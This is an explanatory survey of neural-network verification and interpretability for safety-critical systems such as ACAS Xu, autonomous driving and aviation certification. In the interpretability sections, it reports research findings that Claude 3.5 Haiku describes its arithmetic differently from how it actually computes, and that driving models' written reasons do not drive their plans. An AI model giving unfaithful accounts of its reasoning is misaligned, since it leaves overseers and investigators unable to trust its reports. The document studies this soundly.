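ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, one of a family the FAA has been developing. Its inputs are the distance to another aircraft (the intruder), two angles, the speed of each aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and its own previous advice. It outputs one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second.

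The original design stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers. Engineers therefore trained 45 networks to reproduce the table, one for each combination of the previous advice and a fixed value of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers and 300 ReLUs, and it scores every possible answer, with the lowest score marking the best. Together, the networks take up less than 3 megabytes, about 700 times less than the table. But the table has a finite number of entries, and a network also gives answers for all the values between them. Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient to show that a continuous network has no faulty region.

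Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It represents each ReLU by two variables, its input and its output, and at first doesn't enforce the relation between them. It then searches for values that satisfy all the inequalities and repairs any ReLU whose variables violate that relation. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for a ReLU only after repairing that ReLU five times. After splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds on the variables often determined whether each of the others was on or off.

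Katz and colleagues formulated ten properties, some for many of the networks and some for only one.

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" scores below a fixed limit | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
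| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | all proved | 11 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | false | 11 hours |
| Three other checks for consistent advice in one region | 1 each | all proved | 83 hours |

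The times exclude attempts that ended without an answer and add up to about ten days. For the 41 proofs in the first row, Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits, or 37,000 per network, while each network has up to 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns. Earlier specialised tools could handle only networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 ReLUs.

The 35 failures in the second row were caused by a problem with the requirement. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so after a turn they may rate "clear of conflict" worst even if the intruder is far away. The researchers later judged this acceptable. An assessor would want to know who made that judgement and on what grounds, because relaxing a requirement after the network has failed it is an easy way to get a proof.

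### From single answers to whole encounters

Each of the ten properties concerns a single output, but ACAS Xu gives advice repeatedly during an encounter, and the whole sequence has to prevent a collision. Suppose a network outputs "strong left" whenever the aircraft points slightly right of the intruder and "strong right" whenever it points slightly left. Because it never outputs "clear of conflict" with an intruder ahead, the network satisfies both properties in the third row of the table, but it steers the aircraft straight at the intruder.

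To rule this out, a verifier has to follow a loop in which the network's advice changes the aircraft's course, the new course changes the network's inputs, and those inputs determine the next advice. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) therefore argued that a safety guarantee must include the motion of the aircraft. Its worked examples, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, are the experimental systems that the DLR researchers later used to measure data coverage. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that no one had yet proved that the ACAS Xu networks prevent a collision from every starting position.

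Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, rounded the state of an encounter to a grid with a finite number of cells, then worked backwards from collisions to find the situations that could lead to them. If this search never reaches a permitted starting position, the rounded system is safe. When the search did reach one, they made the grid finer and tried again. They eventually found encounters in which the aircraft collide even without rounding. The networks were an early prototype, so the result isn't evidence about a system in service, but it does show that aircraft can collide even when several properties of a network's answers have been correctly proved.

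Closed-loop proofs are difficult because errors accumulate. A verifier that follows an encounter forwards must slightly overestimate the set of possible positions at each step, and after enough steps the overestimate may include a collision that cannot really happen. One way round this is to prove facts about the network alone and pass them to conventional tools that check the rest of the system, as *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) does. For an ACAS Xu network, the paper established 177 safe regions of inputs. In 125 of them the network could not give any wrong advice, but in the other 52 the proof excluded only particular wrong answers.

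*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) builds on an earlier proof of which advice keeps an aircraft able to avoid a collision. That proof used a logic designed for moving systems. The new method checks that the network only ever gives advice from the permitted set, which is a property of individual outputs. For vertical collision avoidance, it either proved this or listed all the exceptions in 47 to 300 seconds. A successful proof holds for an encounter of any length, but it depends on the assumed motion of both aircraft, so it doesn't cover a pilot who reacts more slowly than the logic assumes.

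### The 2026 competition

Researchers compare verifiers every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP. The organisers run all the verifiers on rented computers of equal cost and set a time limit for each problem. In 2017 Reluplex took ten days to check the ACAS Xu properties. The competition now includes 186 ACAS Xu problems and allows 116 seconds for each.

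*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the latest regular track had 3,373 problems and 467 networks. The table shows seven of the thirteen verifiers. Its last column counts wrong answers together with reported violations that lacked a valid counterexample.

| Verifier | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Total | Incorrect or unsupported |
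|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 14 |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 254 | 955 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the problems. It combines bound propagation with branch and bound and runs on a graphics processor. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that searches for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation without splitting, solved 46%.

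These percentages are weaker evidence about large networks than they seem. Nearly a third of the problems concern small sentence classifiers with 30 inputs and about 4,000 weights, while VGG-16, an image network with 138 million weights, supplied only 18 problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) explains that some of these 18 allow just one pixel to change and others allow all 150,528 pixel values to change. Changing one pixel leaves most of the ReLUs fixed, so the number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty.

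Researchers also shrink networks until verifiers can handle them. Vision transformers, a type of image network, are usually very large, but the competition's have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 weights. They classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. A tool called ReluSplitter can make a property harder to prove without changing any of the network's outputs, by rewriting the network so that more of its ReLUs can switch. A verifier's failure to find a proof is therefore not evidence that a network is unsafe.

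### Bugs in the verifier

A proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it, and verifiers contain bugs like other software. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, but the organisers usually don't know the right answer. If two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network. A verifier that wrongly claims a proof still gets the points if nobody finds a counterexample.

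A tool may have few known errors simply because its errors are hard to expose. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, improves the most promising ones and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these "proofs" as unsound, yet the organisers recorded only two incorrect results for it.

Two sets of problems test for unsoundness directly. One consists of 100 logic puzzles written as networks, half with a solution and half without, so the organisers know every answer in advance. The other contains counterexamples that its designers made hard to find by the usual search. Agate's developer traced the program's invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that wrote them out, so its 955 failures don't mean that it produced 955 false proofs.

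Rounding is a subtler source of error, because most proofs treat numbers as exact but computers round them. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed and regularly checked the accumulated error, but Katz and colleagues conceded that these checks did not guarantee soundness. In earlier competitions, the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small amount, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the limits exactly. If its output satisfies them only to within 0.0001, the counterexample still earns points but cannot overturn another verifier's proof. The organisers admit that borderline cases may still depend on how a particular computer does the arithmetic, and the processor in a car or aircraft may do it differently.

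The second-placed verifier, Vibecheck, adds a further complication because its two developers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. The organisers recorded no incorrect results for it, which is encouraging but, as with SobolBox, limited evidence. An assessor would have a better reason to trust any of these programs if it produced each proof as a file that a much simpler program could check. Ladner and colleagues list this as a long-term goal for the competition.

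### Two brightness levels

For networks that process images, researchers most often try to prove local robustness. A network is locally robust at a test image if it gives the correct label to every image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a small limit ε. Researchers usually write ε as a fraction of the brightness range, so 2/255 allows each value to move up or down by two levels. A proof of local robustness rules out every adversarial example within ε of the test image.

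Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and provably keeps classifying correctly within the limit. The table gives figures for six recent networks that their developer, Kaulen, describes as state of the art. CIFAR-10 consists of very small colour pictures in ten categories, and TinyImageNet has slightly larger pictures in 200 categories. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, had 1,000 seconds per image.

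| Images and limit | Network | Correct on unchanged images | Correct and proved | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

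Networks with ordinary training exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The network trained for a guarantee against changes of up to eight brightness levels is nearly 40 percentage points less accurate on unchanged images, and the guarantee holds for only about a third of them. The first two rows also show how much certified accuracy depends on the verifier. The wide network has lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but if every case the verifier left undecided turned out to be robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%.

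The loss of accuracy comes from training for provability. This training reduces an upper bound on the network's error over all permitted changes to each training image, rather than the error on the image itself. The bound often comes from interval arithmetic, which is fast but loose. In the tiny network above, interval arithmetic gave 4 although the true maximum was 2. Training that had to push this bound down to 3 might multiply the output by three quarters, which would lower the true maximum to 1.5. The network would lose part of its output range to satisfy a bound that was twice the true maximum. In a deep network the bound gets looser with each layer, and the loss of range grows with it. The six networks in the table use a compromise that mixes the interval bound with the error on adversarial examples.

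Randomised smoothing gets a guarantee without analysing the inside of the network. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes a vote. A small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't alter the vote much. If the noise is bell-shaped with standard deviation σ, and the winning class would get at least a share p of all possible votes, no change shorter than

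R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the winner. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies.

Suppose σ is a quarter of the brightness range and the network gives the same answer on all of 1,000 noisy copies. By the 3/n rule, p is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, which gives R = 0.25 × 2.75 ≈ 0.69. The attack described earlier changed each of 10,000 pixels by two brightness levels, so its length is 2/255 × √10,000 ≈ 0.78, just outside the guarantee. If the network gives the same answer on all of 10,000 copies, R rises to 0.86, which is enough to cover the attack.

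Smoothing works for networks far too large for exact verifiers, because it only needs to run them. But processing 30 camera images per second would require 30,000 runs per second for the weaker of these guarantees and 300,000 for the stronger. The network must also recognise objects through heavy noise, which reduces its accuracy. The guarantee applies to the vote, not to a single run of the network, and has a small chance of being wrong. Two of the competition's verifiers, NNV and its successor n2v, can also provide statistical guarantees when a network is too large for exact analysis.

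Even a perfect robustness proof covers only a tiny part of what a pedestrian detector must do. If each pixel in a 100-by-100-pixel greyscale image may change by up to two brightness levels, it can take five values, which gives up to 5¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ images that all look the same to a person. But if the pedestrian moves one pixel to the right, the pixels along the edge of a dark coat may change by a hundred levels, and the proof no longer applies. Kwiatkowska and Zhang reproduce a dashboard photograph in which turning one pixel green makes a network read a red traffic light as green. The proof wouldn't cover that change either, because the pixel changes by far more than two levels. A robustness proof also starts from a labelled image, so it can't make up for gaps in the data.

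### Cameras, runways and overtaking

Some researchers have tried to replace pixel noise with physical changes. The task in MetaRoom, one of the competition's problem sets, is to determine whether a network still recognises an indoor object after the camera moves. The problems use calculated limits on how bright or dark each pixel could become during the movement. The movements are about 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees, much less than a vehicle's vibration.

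Another approach puts a second network in front of the one under examination. Kaulen and colleagues describe a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. Researchers trained an image generator to produce the camera's view from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers representing variations in the surroundings. Joining the generator to the controller produces a network with only four inputs, so a verifier can check every position within a given range instead of small changes to one photograph. The property to be proved is that the steering command stays close to a simple linear formula, which researchers can then use to analyse the aircraft's motion. This is much closer to a useful safety claim, but X contains only images that the generator can produce. If it never produces a wet taxiway or a shadow across the centre line, the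 proof doesn't cover those conditions.

For object detection, the competition uses a reduced version of YOLO, a widely used detector. The property to prove is that at least one box still identifies the right object with enough confidence after any small change to the pixels. The images are 52 by 52 pixels, so a distant pedestrian would be a few pixels tall.

The European work on camera-based landing has relied on other kinds of evidence. EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean studied a visual landing guidance system in 2019 and 2020. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports that the study's safety assessment combined guarantees about how well a network generalises to new data with runtime monitoring and filtering of the network's output.

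Proofs have been more useful for networks whose inputs are already meaningful quantities. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) examines a network that suggests how a car should move on a highway. Its 84 inputs describe the car's speed, the nearest vehicles in each direction and the road. Its output is a probability distribution over sideways speeds and forward accelerations. The safety property is that the average suggested speed to the left stays below a limit whenever there is a vehicle on the left.

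They converted the network into linear inequalities with one extra yes-or-no variable for each neuron. For a ReLU with input z between l and u and output y, the usual inequalities are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua and y ≤ z − l(1 − a), where a is 0 or 1.

These constraints force y = z if a = 1, and y = 0 if a = 0. A standard optimisation program can then search for the highest sideways speed the network could suggest when a vehicle is alongside. Cheng and colleagues did this for six four-layer networks trained on the same data.

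| Neurons per layer | Highest possible sideways speed | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 m/s | 5 seconds |
| 20 | 0.47 m/s | 9 minutes |
| 25 | 2.11 m/s | 28 seconds |
| 40 | 1.96 m/s | 11 minutes |
| 50 | 1.73 m/s | 3.7 hours |
| 60 | not found, but never above 3 m/s | 3.1 hours for the 3 m/s limit |

The differences between the networks are probably the most useful finding. If the car alongside is 1.5 metres away, contact would take about three seconds at 0.47 m/s but only 0.7 seconds at 2.11 m/s. Cheng and colleagues had checked that the training data contained no such manoeuvres, but still found that not every network trained on it met the safety requirement. The proof showed which networks did. Random tests might not have, if the worst suggestions occur only for rare combinations of the 84 inputs.

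For the largest network, in the last row, the program could not find the maximum in the time available, but it could prove a looser limit of 3 m/s, which is a common compromise. At that speed the car would cross the gap in half a second, so the proof has little value for safety. All six results also assume that the list of nearby vehicles is correct. If the camera fails to detect the car on the left, that car is missing from the 84 inputs, and the property does not limit the speed the network may output for moving towards it.

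## Why networks are hard to understand, and whether safety needs it

Verifiers proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks without showing why a network outputs one advisory rather than another. Testing can likewise show that a detector finds 98% of the pedestrians in a test set without showing what in the images it responds to. Developers then have little basis for predicting whether it will detect a wheelchair user at dusk. An explanation would help them, but they need a different kind from the one a pilot or driver needs.

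### Engineers, investigators and pilots

The second issue of EASA's machine learning guidance, published in March 2024, has 19 objectives on explainability. Nine concern engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, who want to know why the model behaves as it does and what it will do in other situations. The other ten concern people who use the system at work, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers.

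For the engineers' group, an applicant has to list who needs explanations and why, and document the methods that will supply them. The explanations should at least strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help to find remaining bias, and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviour. They can describe a single output or the whole model, for instance by showing the images that activate each part of the model most strongly. EASA lists several methods for each as examples. It also concedes that its development process may not make a neural network's inner design transparent enough.

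The remaining six objectives for this group deal with confidence estimates, monitoring and recording. The recorded data must let investigators reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident. From this sequence, they can learn what the network did, though not why. But they can also run the same network on the recorded images, edit the images and find out which changes would have prevented the error.

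A pilot needs an explanation that is clear, relevant to the task, valid, suitably detailed and available in time. In EASA's example, a system that can lower the undercarriage should tell the crew before doing so, because the extended wheels change how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, however, the crew may have no use for an explanation until afterwards. The simulated collision-avoidance manoeuvres described earlier began about 30 seconds before closest approach, and a pilot would take about half that time to read a 60-word explanation.

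Shortening the explanation can also make it less accurate. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes this tension between conciseness and accuracy as central. For example, "No Entry sign ahead on the left" is a good alert for a taxiing crew, but it gives an assessor no reason to think that the network will recognise the next sign.

The pilot's need for explanations also disappears if nobody is on board or supervising, so EASA sees no need to give them to end users of fully autonomous systems. Engineers still need explanations at every level of automation, and how much they need depends mainly on how serious a failure would be.

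EASA doesn't aim simply to increase trust. A good explanation can warn the pilot that the system is malfunctioning, which should make the pilot trust it less. The objective on validity is therefore important, because a clear and prompt explanation that is wrong could be worse than none. Yet the objective is one sentence long and, unlike most of the others, has no suggested means of compliance.

### Wheels, dogs and umbrellas

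The most basic reason networks are hard to understand is that a trained network has no named parts that match its requirements, which also prevents traceability. In *Explainability First!*, Borg (2019) considers extending trace links to the model's architecture or even to particular training examples, but a reviewer couldn't follow any of those links to a part that detects children at night, because the developers never built one.

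It is hard to find such parts by observing which neurons respond to what, because one neuron can respond to several concepts and one concept can be spread over many neurons. In 2020, Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, and found a neuron that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They also found a fairly clear car detector, which responded to windows above wheels. The next layer spread this information over many neurons that otherwise seemed to respond mostly to dogs.

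A network can gain from this arrangement, which researchers call superposition, because it can represent more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose that a layer has only two neurons but must represent three concepts:

wheel = (1, 0), dog = (−0.5, 0.87), umbrella = (−0.5, −0.87).

To read a concept, the next layer multiplies the two neurons' values by the concept's two numbers and adds the results. If the image contains only a wheel, the neurons hold (1, 0). The reading for "wheel" is 1, and the readings for "dog" and "umbrella" are −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero. The layer reads each of the three concepts correctly when it occurs alone. If a wheel and a dog occur together, the neurons hold (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for both fall to 0.5. A detector that reports anything above 0.6 would find either one alone but miss both when they appear together.

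Nobody would predict this failure by looking at the two neurons separately. The first neuron reacts to all three concepts and the second to two of them. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, so the interference between any two concepts is usually much weaker, but far more concepts can interfere.

Another difficulty is that the same training process can produce many different programs. D'Amour and colleagues at Google (2020) trained one image network 50 times, varying only the random starting weights and other random choices during training. The resulting networks' accuracies typically differed by about a tenth of a percentage point on ordinary test images, but by more than two points on artificially pixelated ones. Cheng and colleagues' highway networks, which also differed in size, showed a similar spread. An explanation of one trained network may therefore not apply to its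 replacement, even if both get the same test score.

Finally, an explanation can be convincing without describing the computation. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the sum, another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens. A reader who knows arithmetic would accept that explanation, but it wouldn't help anyone predict the model's mistakes.

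### Heat maps

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that mattered most to a network's output. The simplest kind uses the same calculation attackers use to find adversarial examples. For each pixel, a program computes how much the network's score would change if that pixel were slightly brighter. It then colours the pixels with the largest effects. If a detector reports a pedestrian but the coloured area covers the hedge behind her, the developers have reason to suspect that the detector is relying on a false cue.

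A map of this kind describes the network only near one input. The tiny network in the proof by hand computed

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

At x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.8, both ReLUs are on and y = 2x₁, so the map shows that x₂ has no effect. If x₁ falls to 0.7, the second ReLU switches off and y becomes x₁ + x₂, so both inputs matter equally. An assessor who relied on the first map would conclude that x₂ is irrelevant, which is wrong for half of all possible inputs.

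Researchers have developed many variations, partly to get cleaner pictures. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image, and Grad-CAM combines the patterns in a late layer into a coarse heat map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether such maps depend on the network at all. In one, the tester replaces the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compares the maps before and after. In the other, the tester trains a network on randomly shuffled labels, which makes it useless, and checks whether its maps still look sensible.

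Some methods produced nearly the same map in either case. Adebayo and colleagues compared them to edge detection, which traces the outlines in a picture without any training or model. Most people notice the pedestrian first in a photograph of one, so a map that outlines the pedestrian looks like proof that the network noticed the pedestrian too, even if the method only traced edges. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods fully passed both checks, and it reproduces maps that clearly trace a handwritten zero even though the network could do no better than guess the digit.

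The results for particular methods vary. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, counts SmoothGrad among the methods that passed in 2018, though it notes that the maps after randomisation were noisy edge drawings rather than pure noise. *FedXCrop* (2026), which studies a network that recognises apple leaf diseases, repeated the weight test on 40 images. The table gives the correlation between the maps before and after randomisation, where 1 means that both rank the pixels in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.

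| Layers with random weights | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Final classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Also the four blocks before it | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

With a random classifier, the network no longer connected anything in the leaf with a disease, but SmoothGrad still highlighted much the same pixels. SmoothGrad had been better than Grad-CAM at pointing to the diseased spots, but some of that success must have come from how the leaf looks rather than from what the classifier had learned.

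However, neither a high correlation nor a pass is conclusive. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites a finding by Binder and colleagues (2023) that similarity scores can stay deceptively high when only the upper layers are random, because some structure from the input survives. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be useless for the task.

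It also describes a more direct check. Developers start with a blurred image and restore its pixels, beginning with those the map ranks as most important. If the map is faithful, the network's score should rise quickly. But a half-restored image is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may respond to it strangely whether or not the map is faithful. Even a faithful map shows only which parts of the image the network used. If it highlights a construction worker's jacket, the developers still don't know whether the network used the colour, the reflective strips or the shape of the shoulders.

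The National Academies describe explanations of this kind as "data debuggers", which help developers find and repair false cues. They also include methods that trace an output back to influential training examples. Like an ordinary debugger, these tools take a lot of human work. Someone who spends 30 seconds on each map needs more than eight hours to review a thousand images, and could easily miss a false cue that matters in one image out of 5,000.

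### Searching for concepts

Concept tests ask whether a network uses an idea that people can name. Kim and colleagues introduced the best-known version, TCAV, in 2018. To find out whether a bear classifier relies on snow, a tester collects pictures with snow and random pictures without it, runs both sets through the network and records the neurons' values in one layer. A simple program then finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of values. The direction at right angles to this boundary, v, represents "more snow". For each picture of a bear, the tester calculates

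S = ∇h(a) · v,

where a is the picture's values in that layer and ∇h(a) describes how the score for "bear" changes as those values change. A positive S means that a little more snow would raise the score. If S is positive for 90% of the bear pictures, and directions made from random sets of pictures give results near 50%, the network is probably treating snow as evidence of a bear.

Unlike a heat map, this test gives a result for a whole class of images, and an assessor can understand it. But it only covers concepts that somebody has thought to test, such as snow. The direction may also represent something that accompanies the concept, such as overcast light, rather than the concept itself. Nicolson and colleagues reported in 2025 that the directions for one concept can be inconsistent between layers, mix with related concepts and depend on where the concept appears in the image.

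Sparse autoencoders look for concepts that nobody has named in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to rebuild a layer's values x from a large set of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, using only a few at a time:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, and each f is zero or positive and measures how strongly its direction is present. Training penalises both the error in reconstructing x and the sum of the f values, so most of them are zero for any one input. Given enough examples from the two-neuron layer above, such a program could recover separate directions for wheels, dogs and umbrellas. People or language models then name each direction by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

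The procedure has produced many directions with convincing names in large language models, but recent results raise doubts about their reliability. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same layer of the same language model from different random starting points and found that only about 30% of the directions were shared. Heap and colleagues (2025) applied an equivalent of the 2018 randomisation check and found that directions from language models with random weights got interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. A Google DeepMind team reported the same year that classifiers built on these directions were worse at spotting unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests than a simple linear classifier on the raw neuron values.

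Circuit tracing tries to follow a computation from input to output. Anthropic's 2025 method first trains a more readable replacement for parts of a language model, made of sparse features like those above. For a chosen prompt, a program calculates how much each active feature contributes to each later one and discards the weak links, leaving a diagram that people can study. The researchers then test the diagram by changing features in the original model. Given a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, it answered "Sacramento".

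That experiment is better evidence than a plausible picture because it confirmed a prediction about the effect of a change. But the method's coverage is limited. The replacement model gave the same next word as the original about half the time. The researchers also wrote that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those diagrams captured only part of what the model was doing. Safety assessors care mostly about rare failures, which could lie entirely in the part the diagrams leave out. The models studied were also language models, and nobody has published a comparable account of a complete pedestrian detector in service.

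### Driving models that give reasons

Some newer driving systems generate explanations of their actions, which may make them easier to understand. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a sentence or two such as "a pedestrian is stepping off the kerb, so I will slow down", and produces a planned path. Passengers could read the explanation during the drive, and investigators could read it after a crash. How much it helps investigators depends on whether the stated reason caused the action.

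In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained driving models on a large set of recorded scenes with and without written reasoning. The planning scores barely changed without the reasoning, but fell sharply without information about the car's own motion and route. They suggest that the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not influence the plan.

However, an average planning score may hide an effect of reasoning. A car travelling along a straight road at 30 km/h will usually still be doing so three seconds later, so a model can plan most of a route well by continuing the previous motion. Reasoning might matter only in the few seconds when a child runs into the road. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) raises a different objection, that comparing separately trained models can't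 show what a given model's path depends on. It proposes changing the written reasons of existing models and checking whether the path changes to match. It also removes an important object from the camera image to see whether the reasoning and the path change together.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports an experiment of this type on two models, AlpaMayo-1.5 and OpenREAD. The experimenters inserted contradictory reasons into the same scene, one calling for emergency braking, one for a turn and one for hard acceleration. The planned paths were nearly identical as long as the model had either the camera images or the car's recent motion. Removing the reasons also left the paths almost unchanged. Only OpenREAD showed any sign of being influenced by the reasons, and only weakly, after the experimenters removed the images.

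Ignoring an absurd instruction is not a fault in itself, since a good driver would also refuse a passenger's instruction to accelerate towards a pedestrian. The removal experiment is stronger evidence that the models don't rely on their stated reasons, because a model that needed them to plan should have done worse without them. At least for these two models, an investigator who found "slowing for pedestrian" in the log should not treat it as the cause of the braking.

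This may get harder to check. According to *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such systems, writing out reasons is too slow for real-time driving, so developers move the reasoning into internal numbers that nobody can read. The survey recommends that future evaluations include experiments that intervene on the reasoning.

### Rudin's alternative

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that developers should stop trying to explain opaque models after the fact. She says a separate explanation cannot be completely faithful to the original model, because if it were, developers could use the explanation instead. For important decisions, she therefore recommends models that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules or sums of simple curves.

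Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. A well-known graph of the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, from an announcement by the US defence research agency DARPA, contained no real data. Researchers who do present data sometimes compare a modern neural network with a decision-tree program from 1984. She adds that developers who can understand a model notice and fix errors in their data, which can make the model more accurate over the course of a project.

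Readable models are also easier to verify. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) proposes assessing a model by its largest deviation from a trusted reference model over all permitted inputs, and finds that this deviation is easier to calculate when the model is interpretable. A decision tree, for example, divides the inputs into regions and gives one answer in each. If the model and the reference are both trees with 50 regions, a program has to check at most 2,500 overlapping pairs of regions, far fewer than the number of on/off patterns in even a small ReLU network.

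Karpathy described a choice between a 90% accurate model that people understand and a 99% accurate one that they don't. Whether developers face this choice depends on the data. According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), the trade-off arises only if none of the accurate models is interpretable.

In tabular data, where each column already means something, such as age or blood pressure, there often is one. The best evidence comes from a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, which Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. A neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors, scored 0.77. The score is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. The researchers still decided against using the network on patients, because a separate, readable model trained on the same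 data had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death.

The pattern was real because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the treatment that had lowered these patients' risk. No test on the old records could have revealed this, since asthmatic patients in the test set had also survived more often. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia data with a model that adds up one visible curve per factor and a few terms for pairs of factors. It scored 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest, which averages hundreds of decision trees. For these patients, using an understandable model did not reduce accuracy. The researchers could also see the curve for asthma and could have corrected it by hand.

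Rudin limits her claim about the trade-off to data with meaningful features, so it doesn't cover images, where a single pixel means almost nothing. In 2019, Brendel and Bethge tried to make an image classifier more readable by having it judge small patches separately and add up the results, which shows how much each patch contributed. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the right answer was among its first five guesses for 87.6% of images in the standard ImageNet test, compared with about 93% for an ordinary network of similar design. The error rate rises from about 7% to 12%, which is a real loss of accuracy but much smaller than the tenfold difference in Karpathy's example. The patch classifier is still only partly readable, because a deep network judges each patch.

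Rudin's group built a network that recognises bird species by comparing parts of a picture with stored examples, such as the beak of a particular bird. The group reports accuracy close to that of ordinary networks. Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) showed that these comparisons can be misleading, since the network may rate two patches as similar when people see no resemblance. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019) concludes that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability may be real in some fields and absent in others, which fits this evidence.

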